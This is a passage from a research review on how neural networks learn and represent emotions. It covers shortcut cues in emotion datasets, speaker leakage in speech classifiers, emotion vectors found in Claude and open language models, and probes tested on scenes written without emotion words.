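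With 256 training examples, the hard feature may have been too difficult to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, used 3,200 examples and a cleaner design. They gave each input two features of the same kind and multiplied one by a large factor, which made it easier to extract (more "available", in their terms) but no more informative. They measured how much each network relied on this feature and subtracted how much the best possible classifier would rely on it given the same data, since some reliance on any informative feature is correct.

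When each feature was right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than the other even when it was less accurate. The bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear steps. Hermann and colleagues prove that, in a simplified kind of two-layer network, adding a common type of nonlinear step creates the bias. They found the same pattern with images containing a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. An image-recognition network relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable.

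An emotion word or a raised voice is an available cue in this sense. Whether someone feels anger or guilt about a broken promise depends on who broke it and whom it hurt, so a network has to combine several facts, as it did for the hard feature in the 2020 experiment. These results imply that a network may not learn the emotion, even if doing so would raise its score, when an easier cue provides most of the improvement.

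Networks can learn a hard feature when a shortcut cannot replace it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, so difficulty alone did not prevent learning. However, the easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the activations, and the hard feature was not visible in a plot of the two main directions of variation. Training the networks on the hard feature first reduced this difference but did not remove it. A representation of emotion could likewise account for much less of the variation than a representation of emotion words, and still support accurate outputs.

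### What emotion datasets give away

Shortcuts are hard to notice because researchers usually take training and test examples from the same collection. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that a misleading cue then works equally well in both, so the results look fine. It describes checking speech data by training a classifier on only the silent parts of the recordings. If the classifier beats chance, the microphone or background noise is revealing the label.

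In text, the most obvious cues are individual words. Pepino and colleagues compared two ways of turning transcripts into numbers. The older one, GloVe, represents "sad" identically in "I am very sad" and "I am not sad at all", while the newer one, BERT, takes the rest of the sentence into account. Averaged over four emotions, a classifier using GloVe correctly identified 49.8% of each emotion's examples in podcast recordings, and one using BERT identified 51.0%. Both classifiers could combine neighbouring words, so the GloVe version might have learned some negations. Still, words and short phrases seem to provide most of the information a text classifier can use on this dataset.

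On IEMOCAP, BERT had a bigger advantage, 55.2% against 47.8%, but the dataset has another weakness. Different actors perform the same scripts, so a network's training data may contain the test dialogue nearly word for word. Pepino and colleagues found that this greatly inflates the scores of text classifiers. When they excluded both the test scripts and the test actors from training, text did no better than sound, which scored 56.0%, whereas in earlier studies text had done much better than sound.

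Speech classifiers have a similar problem with voices. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retrained seven published designs twice, first splitting the recordings at random, as many papers do, so that the same people spoke in the training and test data, and then splitting them so that no test speaker appeared in the training data. Accuracy was lower with new speakers in all 21 pairings of a design with a main dataset, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The table gives some of their results. Chance accuracy is 12.5% for RAVDESS and 14.3% for the other datasets.

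| Design | Dataset | Speakers | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Accuracy, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SAVEE | 4 | 88.1% | 25.0% |
| EmoFormer | RAVDESS | 24 | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| EmoFormer | EARS | 107 | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Classifier on wav2vec 2.0 | RAVDESS | 24 | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Classifier on wav2vec 2.0 | EMO-DB | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% |

In the acted datasets, each actor performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking reveals little about the label. Baah-Mensah and Owusu's conclusion that the networks mostly recognise speakers therefore can't be quite right. A network could instead learn how each actor sounds when performing anger or sadness. It could also recognise recordings, because in several of the original studies researchers made altered copies of each clip, for instance by shifting the pitch, before dividing the data, so copies of the same clip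 ended up in both the training and test sets.

Judging from EARS, copies seem to matter a good deal. It has 749 clips from 107 speakers in seven emotions, an average of one clip per speaker for each emotion. If the clips are spread evenly, a network could have trained on a test speaker's angry voice only through a copy of the test clip itself. The design based on wav2vec 2.0, a speech network pretrained without emotion labels, used no such copies, so its smaller losses of 7 to 26 points are a better estimate of the effect of unfamiliar voices, though they also partly reflect how few voices the datasets contain.

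Speaker identity is a much more direct shortcut in depression detection, because a person's diagnosis is normally the same in all of their recordings. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed between 62% and 67% with features that hardly identified the speaker, and was substantially higher only when information about identity remained.

### Words or tone of voice

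Speech contains words, so a network meant to judge emotion from the voice may rely on the words. In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) generated sentences in a neutral synthetic voice and varied only the text. A speech model's estimates of valence changed with the sentiment of the words, including when they were negated, but its estimates of arousal did not change.

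Using the words makes sense when they carry information about the emotion. Combei found that on MELD, a classifier working from automatic transcripts scored 51.5 and one working from sound scored 49.3, on a measure that balances missed examples against false alarms. Human transcripts raised the first score to 60.9. Classifying from transcripts would fail on RAVDESS, where actors speak each sentence in several emotions. *VoxEmo* (2026) found a similar divide with two audio language models, which take in speech and answer in text. Giving them transcripts usually lowered scores on acted datasets, by up to 46.7 points, but raised one model's scores on six of seven datasets of natural speech.

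Tests with uninformative or misleading words show more clearly whether these models can use tone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of that year on bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. From the audio alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 34.9% of the emotions, against 12.5% for random guessing. Adding the transcript, which had no emotional content, lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni from 34.0% to 19.8%. On sarcastic speech, the best model scored 42.6%, only slightly above the 39.0% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, no model reached 23%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 32.6%.

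Models can fail to describe a speaker's tone even when they have information about it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. Linear probes on the audio-processing parts of four models identified the style of new speakers with 82% to 85% accuracy. When the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers matched the style only 20% to 54% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the probes, which learned the seven categories from examples, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words.

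Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni make a more even comparison because they have nearly the same architecture. Training rewarded Qwen2-Audio only for text output, but rewarded Qwen2.5-Omni for generating speech as well. Qwen2-Audio named the style correctly 19.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7%. For whispering, the figures were 1.2% and 93.9%. Yet probes read the style slightly better from the last layers of Qwen2-Audio. Its information about tone was readable and held across speakers, but had little effect on its answers, so that information would fail the third condition for a representation.

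Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. This is plausible because a model needs information about tone to produce speech with the right tone. But Chroma, another of their models, also learned to generate speech and scored only 22.6%. The two Qwen models may also differ in their training data, so comparing this one pair can't establish the cause.

Training on clips whose words and tone conflict is a more direct way to make a model use tone. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, generated about 78,000 clips by combining sentences from Reddit with the tones of 91 actors. In some clips, a sad voice said something positive, as when a person hides distress behind "I am fine". Before fine-tuning, none of the four audio models tested identified both the tone and the sentiment of the words in more than 2% of these clips.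 Over the whole test set, the three open models identified the tone in 36% to 43% of clips. Fine-tuning on the new data raised this to between 75% and 78%, tested on actors who were not in the training set.

Little of this improvement carried over to other recordings, where accuracy on tone rose by 5.5 points for one model and 1.3 for another, and fell by 3.5 for the third. When three people listened to 150 of the original test clips, their majority judgment matched the intended emotion only 64.6% of the time, so the fine-tuned models agreed with the labels more often than human listeners did. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned traces of the speech generator that people can't hear. Removing the words as a shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the emotion instead.

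### The dispute over faces

Expressions match emotion labels much more closely in photographs of posed faces than in real life. If every angry face in a dataset is scowling, a network can classify anger perfectly by detecting scowls. But if angry people scowl as rarely as Barrett estimates, the same network would miss three quarters of real anger.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues also criticise how researchers collect judgments of faces. Observers agree more when they choose from a short list of emotion words than when they describe a face freely. Annotators of training data usually work from such a list, so part of their agreement may come from the list. A classifier that matches the annotators 95% of the time might have learned which of six words people prefer for each face. That preference is weak evidence of what the person photographed felt.

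Researchers in the basic-emotion tradition reply that this evidence counts against a narrow version of their theory. They argue that natural expressions unfold over time and involve the voice, posture and gaze as well as the face, so a still photograph leaves out much of the signal. They also think people express many more than six emotions, so a scowl that doesn't fit "anger" may fit something more specific, such as concentration. The cross-cultural study of reactions to videos gives this view some support, since people's facial movements predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of reported experience.

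If they are right, richer recordings and finer labels would make expression a better guide to emotion, and a network could gain more from training on it. But these researchers also attribute some mismatches between face and feeling to masking, so they accept that a face can mislead in individual cases. Both sides can therefore agree that a network trained on observers' labels will be wrong about the student who smiles at her rival, though they disagree about how common such cases are.

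### Labels that demand more

One remedy is to use the student's own report of her emotion as the label. Her state can then affect the right answer even when it doesn't show in the photograph, but the network needs other inputs to infer it from. Suppose 80% of smiling students report being happy and 20% report being sad. A network given only their photographs can do no better than predict an 80% chance of happiness for each student, at an average loss of 0.72 bits. If it also receives their exam results and a record of who else was in the room, it can start to separate the two groups, which lowers its loss. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people misremember their feelings or prefer not to admit them.

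Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, propose but have not yet built a dataset with separate labels for the emotion a person shows, the emotion they feel, and whether they are hiding it. The labels for felt emotion and concealment would come from participants' reports or from the design of the experiment, for example showing someone a horror film and recording a neutral face. They warn against treating every mismatch between face and voice as concealment, because it may reflect mixed feelings or a personal style. For the same reason, editing a sad face to look neutral is a useful way to test conflicting cues, but it doesn't produce an example of a person hiding sadness.

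Labels can also cover what caused an emotion and what it meant to the person. Li and colleagues built a test with such labels, consisting of 3,746 questions about 646 video clips. In one clip, a customer tells a shoe-shop employee that he is going to steal the shoes, and the employee stays friendly. The annotations record the employee's surprise and anxiety, the threat that caused them, and the employee's wish to stay professional. A network can't get all of these right by classifying the employee's friendly manner. On 50 sampled questions from each of five tasks, two people averaged 79 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 59.

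Specialised training on emotions did not obviously help. AffectGPT, a model built for emotion understanding, scored 34.6 for recognising what characters felt and showed, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a general model, scored 35.1. The models differ in other ways, but these scores are roughly what we would expect if emotion datasets mostly teach perceived expression.

Li and colleagues also tested models on moments when a character's felt and displayed emotions differed. GPT-5 named the felt emotion in 50% of 58 such moments, and in 60% when given a separate analysis of what the situation meant to each character. For Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, tested on 55 moments, accuracy rose from 40% to 51%. With the analysis, Qwen3-VL largely stopped mistaking the displayed emotion for the felt one (2% of cases), but it still made other errors or gave no answer in 47%.

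Even these labels are observers' judgments, and most of the clips come from films, so there is often no real person to ask. But the annotators had the whole scene, so a network has to use more of it to match them. On the questions about concealment, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and the researchers' own system reported that a character was managing their display in 76% to 96% of the cases where the display matched the feeling. Training on such questions carries a new risk, because if the training set contained mostly forced smiles, a network could score well by assuming that everyone who smiles is hiding something. The training set also needs plenty of sincere smiles, in situations similar enough that only the person's reasons for smiling distinguish them from the forced ones.

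## Predicting human text

Novels, letters and forum posts contain both sincere and forced smiles, often with the reasons for them. A novelist who describes a student smiling at her rival after an exam will usually also mention what the student was thinking or what she wrote to her friend that evening. A language model trained on such text has to predict the consequences of what the student felt, without anyone having to label her emotions.

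### When the next word depends on an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues think pretraining probably rewards representing emotions, because a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

Inferring a character's emotion helps predict some words more than others. Suppose a story reaches "She put down the phone and", and the next word is "smiled" 20% of the time if she is happy and 1% of the time if she is grieving. A network that assigns equal probability to the two emotions should give "smiled" a probability of 10.5%. If she does smile, its loss is 2.25 (using natural logarithms), against 1.61 for a network that has inferred from earlier pages that she is happy. Averaged over both emotions and all possible next words, knowing her emotion reduces the loss by only about 0.06 if "smiled" is the only word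 her emotion affects. But the same inference also helps predict what she says next and whom she visits afterwards, so the reductions in loss add up over a chapter.

A network can predict much of what people write just as well without representing emotions. After "Yours", a business letter continues with "sincerely" or "faithfully" whether the writer is furious or content, and happy and miserable people alike mostly answer "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks". Condolence cards are formulaic too, even though their subject is grief. A network can predict "sorry for your loss" from the word "condolences" without any information about how the sender or the bereaved person feels.

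Fiction also has its own conventions for portraying emotion. Grieving characters probably stare out of rainy windows more often than grieving people do, and a network that predicts novels well will learn such conventions. Text prediction rewards only information about emotions as people write about them.

### A unit that tracks opinion

In an early demonstration, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network, described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, had a single layer of 4,096 units and received no sentiment labels.

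After training the network, Radford and colleagues had it read film reviews from IMDB. They then trained a simple classifier to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using the values of the network's units at the end of each review. With all 4,096 units, the classifier was right 92.88% of the time. When they looked at which units mattered, they found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself, and a threshold on that unit alone was right 92.30% of the time.

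To test whether the unit affected what the network wrote, they fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, lines such as "A waste of time and money." Some reviews written at −1 still contained praise, so the unit strongly influenced the tone but didn't fully control it.

Product reviews are close to ideal for producing a unit like this. A reviewer's opinion affects the adjectives, the complaints and the closing recommendation, so a recurrent network has to carry the opinion forward in its running summary to predict them. But an opinion about a product differs from an emotional state. Someone who wept throughout a film may recommend it warmly, and the unit would presumably register the approval but not the weeping.

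The network did less well on text that was further from its training data. On sentences from film reviews, which resembled its training data because Amazon sells films, it beat the previous best system by 91.8% to 90.2%. On Yelp's reviews of restaurants and other businesses, it scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used only words and short phrases. Its accuracy there rose by little more than one percentage point when the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousand-fold. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network was insensitive to hospitality and atmosphere, which matter in reviews of businesses but not of products. It fell further behind when judging how closely related two descriptions of pictures or videos were, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.79, against 0.87 for the best earlier system. The objective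 had made the network good at what helped to predict Amazon reviews, which rarely describe such scenes.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) extended this work to transformers, where sentiment corresponds to a direction in the activations. According to Hollowell's summary in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the direction affects the network's behaviour, and some of the information about sentiment collects at punctuation marks and names, which carry no sentiment of their own. A transformer that stores sentiment at a full stop has apparently inferred it already, rather than waiting until the information is needed. A single direction may not capture everything about sentiment, however, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the direction researchers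 find can vary with their data and with how they train the probe.

### From stories to emotion vectors

A sentiment direction would put the widow, the hiker facing a bear and the student with the poor result all at the negative end. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for finer distinctions in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude wrote one-paragraph stories for 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". It wrote 12 stories per word on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. The prompt was to convey the emotion without naming it. Hollowell, who later reused the same prompt, checked 300 of the resulting stories by hand and found none that used its own emotion word.

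The researchers then recorded Claude's activations as it read the stories, and averaged them over each story from the 50th token (a word or piece of a word) onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *m*ₑ is the average for all the stories about emotion *e*, and *m* is the average across all the emotions, the vector for *e* starts out as

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

Subtracting *m* removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short and in English. Differences between topics also largely cancel out, because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics.

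The emotion vectors still reflected some influences unrelated to emotion. To reduce these, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the top directions of variation that together accounted for half of the total. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector. For a direction *p* of length 1, this means subtracting (*v*ₑ · *p*)*p* from the emotion vector *v*ₑ. In two dimensions, for example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Their main findings also held without this step.

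The resulting vectors were most active on the parts of a story where a character expressed the emotion or a reader could infer it. They were also active on passages that matched the emotion in documents unrelated to the stories. But they capture emotions as Claude portrays them in very short fiction, where people may be more obviously sad or angry than they are in most writing.

### How much of the map comes from vocabulary

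Related emotions had similar vectors, with fear close to anxiety and sadness close to grief. Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The largest component accounted for about 27% of the variation and ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, this component correlated with the valence ratings at *r* = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The second component accounted for about 14% of the variation and correlated with arousal at *r* = 0.66.

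Claude had already gone through post-training, so these results don't show whether text prediction alone would produce the same map. Hollowell repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, and with only 45 emotions to compare, neither differs reliably from the original. The valence result held across the later layers and with smaller sets of emotions. The arousal correlation typically fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions and was unstable in earlier layers, so Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

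A map like this is weak evidence that a network infers emotions, because stories about fear and stories about terror use similar words even when they name neither. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a much simpler model of word meanings would give a similar result, and Hollowell tested this. A language model first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which ignores the surrounding words. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the embeddings alone. Their arrangement was already much like the one later in the network (0.88, where 1 means identical), and their largest component correlated with valence at 0.48, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.18.

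Much of the map therefore reflects which words the stories contain. Text prediction also produced the embeddings, so the network still learned the map from that objective, but a good word list would have much of the same structure. Arousal is more interesting because the network seems to get it mostly by combining words in context.

How well emotion vectors track arousal also depends on who writes the stories used to extract them. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model read its own stories and the other's. At the best layer, the correlation for valence reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The correlation for arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories. Since both models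 did better with Gemma's stories, the difference probably comes from the stories themselves. Gemma's may have included more signs of arousal, such as pounding hearts and slammed doors. They used only nine stories per emotion from each writer, compared with 1,200 in the original study, so noise could partly explain the weak arousal correlations.

All of these stories came from language models, but *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* used Reddit comments that people had written and other people had labelled with emotions. It measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a probe could tell them apart. The resulting maps matched people's ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B. But the maps were based only on comments that the models had labelled correctly,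 fewer than one in five, so they probably describe the clearest cases.

### From words to situations

A better test of inference is to change the situation while keeping most of the words the same. In one prompt used by Sofroniew and colleagues, someone married for ten years writes that things have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other. Both versions then describe an anniversary party in identical words. In Claude's early layers, the two versions differ mainly at "hard" and "good". In the late layers, the vector for "happy" stays more active in the good version throughout the description of the party, and the difference is very pronounced just before Claude replies.

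A similar change happens with negation. When someone writes that they are not feeling a certain emotion, the vector for that emotion is active at the emotion word in the early layers, but its activation falls nearly to zero by the late layers. The early layers seem to represent the emotional associations of individual words, while the late layers seem to represent what the words mean together.

In a third prompt, a user writes that they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The higher dose is dangerous. The early layers show no clear difference between the two versions, but in the late layers the vector for "terrified" is more active for the higher dose. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector doesn't match what they feel or display. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as an assessment of the situation.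 That assessment is useful for predicting a worried reply, but it means that an active emotion vector does not always represent the emotional state of someone in the text.

Different models make this change at different depths. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found a fairly abrupt reorganisation between layers 22 and 26 of 46. One sign was that the typical rank of an emotion's own word in its vector's ordering of the 256,000 vocabulary tokens rose from about 23,700th at layer 22 to about 5,400th at layer 23.

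Van der Ben and colleagues found opposite patterns across the layers of their two models. In Apertus, the largest component had almost no correlation with valence until just past halfway, then exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation was highest in the first 40% of the layers. When Gemma was given Apertus's stories, the correlation fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only slightly. A researcher who looked only at the layer two-thirds of the way through the network, as in the study of Claude, would have found a clear valence component in Apertus and almost none in Gemma. Yet the overall arrangement of the emotions in Gemma changed little between layers, so the model probably still had information about valence, but something else had become the largest difference between the vectors.

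### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly followed the user's emotion while Claude read a message, and the emotion of the coming reply once it was about to answer. This is more local than the running record of each character's feelings that a network predicting a novel might be expected to keep. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply, such as one from a person whose boss has just fired them after fifteen years. The emotion vectors at the end of the message were only weakly related to those at the last token before Claude's reply (*r* = 0.11). The activations just before the reply predicted the emotions in the reply at 0.87, against 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message.

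The researchers also looked for a representation of a lasting mood. They collected dialogues in which a speaker had a particular emotion and expressed it, hid it or talked about something else, then trained a probe to identify the emotion from the activations. On new dialogues of the same kind, the probe was right 76% of the time when the speaker was hiding the emotion and 39% of the time when the conversation was about a neutral topic, where chance was about 7%.

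This looked like success until they ran the probe on ordinary documents. It responded weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues, which would make it another shortcut. (They did find a separate representation of "deflected" emotion, for example when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry.)

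A transformer may not need to keep a lasting record of each person's emotion. In 16 test passages, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. At each mention, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The network could apparently retrieve the emotion from the earlier text when it became relevant, which is all that next-token prediction requires. If Claude does keep a lasting record, Sofroniew and colleagues think it could be in a nonlinear form or in the stored values that a transformer retrieves from earlier text. Their method would detect neither.

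A conversation involves at least two people's emotions at once. To separate them, the researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had an independently chosen emotion, and extracted vectors for each party's emotion both when that party was speaking and when the other was. The vectors for the speaker's emotion were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. The listener's emotions had separate vectors, nearly at right angles to the speaker's but arranged relative to one another in much the same way. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference.

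Claude seems to organise its representations of emotions by who is speaking, with no separate set for itself. This suits predicting dialogue, since the next words come from the current speaker, whoever that is. The listener's emotion matters mainly for how the speaker will respond to it, and the listener vectors did appear to partly encode the speaker's likely reaction.

The vectors are less precise than this account might suggest. Hollowell ran Gemma 2's vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and found that just over half of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Many of the numerals were in placeholders for people's names, which fits the earlier finding that sentiment collects at names. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66% of the time), so part of the effect has nothing to do with emotions. But a patent for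 a combustion engine was among the strongest passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Sixteen fear-related vectors also shared most of their top passages, and Hollowell describes them as acting like a single detector of racing hearts. The difference between "frightened" and "scared" in the map seems to matter little where these vectors respond most strongly.

### Across languages

Emotion vectors are similar across languages, which suggests that networks learn more than which English words go together. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) derived emotion vectors from neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions, then compared them with vectors from eight collections of human writing, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays. In three families of open models, the average similarity was between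 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means the same direction, and the English collections scored only slightly higher than the others. The base models also showed this pattern.

However, probes that used these activations identified the emotion of individual texts only 39% to 47% of the time, above chance but far from reliable. Averaging over many texts can reveal a common direction that is of little use for identifying the emotion of any one of them. Reichman and colleagues also found that their largest component resembled valence, but the second looked more like a person's sense of control, and arousal came fourth. The order of the dimensions evidently depends on which emotions and texts researchers choose.

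Their results also differ from the 2017 experiment, in which the review network concentrated the information in one place. The information was apparently spread more widely in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer trained on all kinds of text. On average, 75% of the neurons in each layer could distinguish one of six basic emotions from the rest with high accuracy. This figure may be inflated, because the rewritten sentences made the emotion as plain as possible, and many neurons could have been responding to the wording.

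*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how two models represent emotions in English and Chinese. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret, to build a space of features for 26 emotions in each language. Valence and arousal organised both spaces. However, the analysis used single words, and the method that produced the final maps took the emotion labels as an input, so the method itself produced some of the grouping. The study is therefore better evidence that models have similar emotion concepts in the two languages than that they can follow a character's emotions in either.

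### When emotion representations appear

There is little direct evidence about how these representations develop, partly because few developers release checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at intervals during training. Reichman and colleagues leave the question to future work. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied emotions across checkpoints, mainly those of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue so that it could follow instructions, extracted vectors for six emotions, and added each vector while the model wrote. ChatGPT rated how strongly the answers expressed the emotion.

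Adding the anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, and then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and the effects were weaker. The model could express anger on request well before the anger vector had a notable effect, which might suggest that it learned to imitate anger before it learned to represent it.

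The experiment can't establish that. A vector may fail because the method found a poor direction, and She et al. describe the early vectors as mostly noise. The prompts they used to find the vectors named the emotion, so the anger vector could partly reflect the word "anger". They also added vectors at the same strength throughout training, although the overall size of a network's activations can change considerably over that time.

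Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adjusted for this last problem and found very different timings. They studied character traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) in OLMo-3 7B, and found vectors that could steer it after only 0.22% of pretraining. Their method could not have worked much earlier, because it needs a model that can already write coherent text showing the trait. Humour, which is harder to write, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early vectors also pointed only roughly in their final direction, with a similarity of about 0.3. Traits are not emotions, and the two studies used different models and methods, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.22% and 68% is due to emotions developing later.

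The effect of a model's size is similarly uncertain. Hollowell cites work by Zhang and Zhong in which the arrangement of emotions was sharper in larger models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that larger models form more complex hierarchies of emotions, though they examined output probabilities rather than activations.

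None of these studies tests whether a model in training can infer an emotion that a character doesn't show. The closest comparison is with false beliefs, which are also hidden mental states. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees the move or doesn't. Each passage ends just before stating where the second character looks for the object or thinks it is. A model that keeps track of what the second character knows should assign the original place a higher probability if that character missed the move.

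Models succeeded only if they were large enough and had trained on enough text. Pythia models, which trained on roughly a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did no better despite training on more text, and only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pretraining. The models generally learned to report basic facts, such as where the object was, before they could handle beliefs about it.

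Even the larger models' success depended on the verb in the last sentence. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, they beat chance on false beliefs when that sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere, but did worse than chance when it said that the character "looks for" it. Late in training, the largest model also became more likely to choose the original place after "thinks" when the character had watched the move and knew the new place. Rivière and colleagues conclude that the models build only partly coherent pictures of a scene. If models learn to handle hidden emotions in the same way, a model might handle "she was secretly devastated" long before it could infer from an exam result and a watching rival that a smile is forced.

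## How to tell a represented emotion from an imitated one

A network given the sentence "she was secretly devastated" can get the emotion from the word "devastated". The simplest way to test whether it can identify the emotion without such words is to remove them from the text.

### Removing the emotion words

Keeman wrote 96 short scenes like the one at the widow's table, under a rule against emotion words and descriptions of anyone's inner state. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation. Grief, for instance, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Keeman also used 96 neutral texts on the same topics and 80 texts in which people name their emotions. Keeman trained linear probes on the activations of six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

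AUROC measures how well a probe separates emotional from neutral texts. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen emotional text higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the scenes without emotion words, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 within the first 9% to 38% of the layers.

Identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder. The probes scored 0.999 or 1.000 on the texts with emotion words, and between 0.933 and 0.989 on the scenes. In the weakest model, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 15. Scores fell the most in the 1-billion-parameter models.

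Keeman's emotional scenes were more vivid than the neutral texts, so the first probe might have been detecting vividness rather than emotion. To check, Keeman wrote 24 vivid texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and ran them through the smallest instruction-tuned model. The probe gave them an average probability of 4% of being emotional, with a high of 34% for a description of a salt flat. However, these texts also left out relationships, urgency, danger and anything at stake for a person, so the probe could be detecting that something important is happening to someone. A description of a surgeon calmly finishing a risky operation would be a harder test.

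The eight-way probe may have used topics as a shortcut. Each combination of emotion and situation has four scenes, so if the training and test sets mix situations, a probe tested on the widow's table scene has probably trained on other bereavements. Keeman checked whether scenes with the same emotion but different topics resembled each other more than scenes with different emotions. None of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests, but Keeman estimated only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences as small as most of those observed.

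Transfer between the two collections is better evidence. Probes trained only on the texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes, and probes trained only on the scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. Different people wrote the two collections, so the transfer is unlikely to come from a list of emotion words or a memory of particular situations. The networks seem to represent grief in partly the same way whether a text names it or only implies it.

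Keeman also tried patching, which means copying activations from one text into the network while it processes another. The paper counts a patch as successful if it shifts the network towards the emotion of the source text. When a text with emotion words and a scene shared an emotion, six or seven of eight patches succeeded at the best layers. When the emotions differed, for example with activations from a rage text copied into a grief scene, all 17 did. Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, which helps the network classify the scene correctly. But success in that example means the network became more likely to answer "rage", so the patch would have carried the specific emotion. The numbers are also too small to support a firm conclusion.

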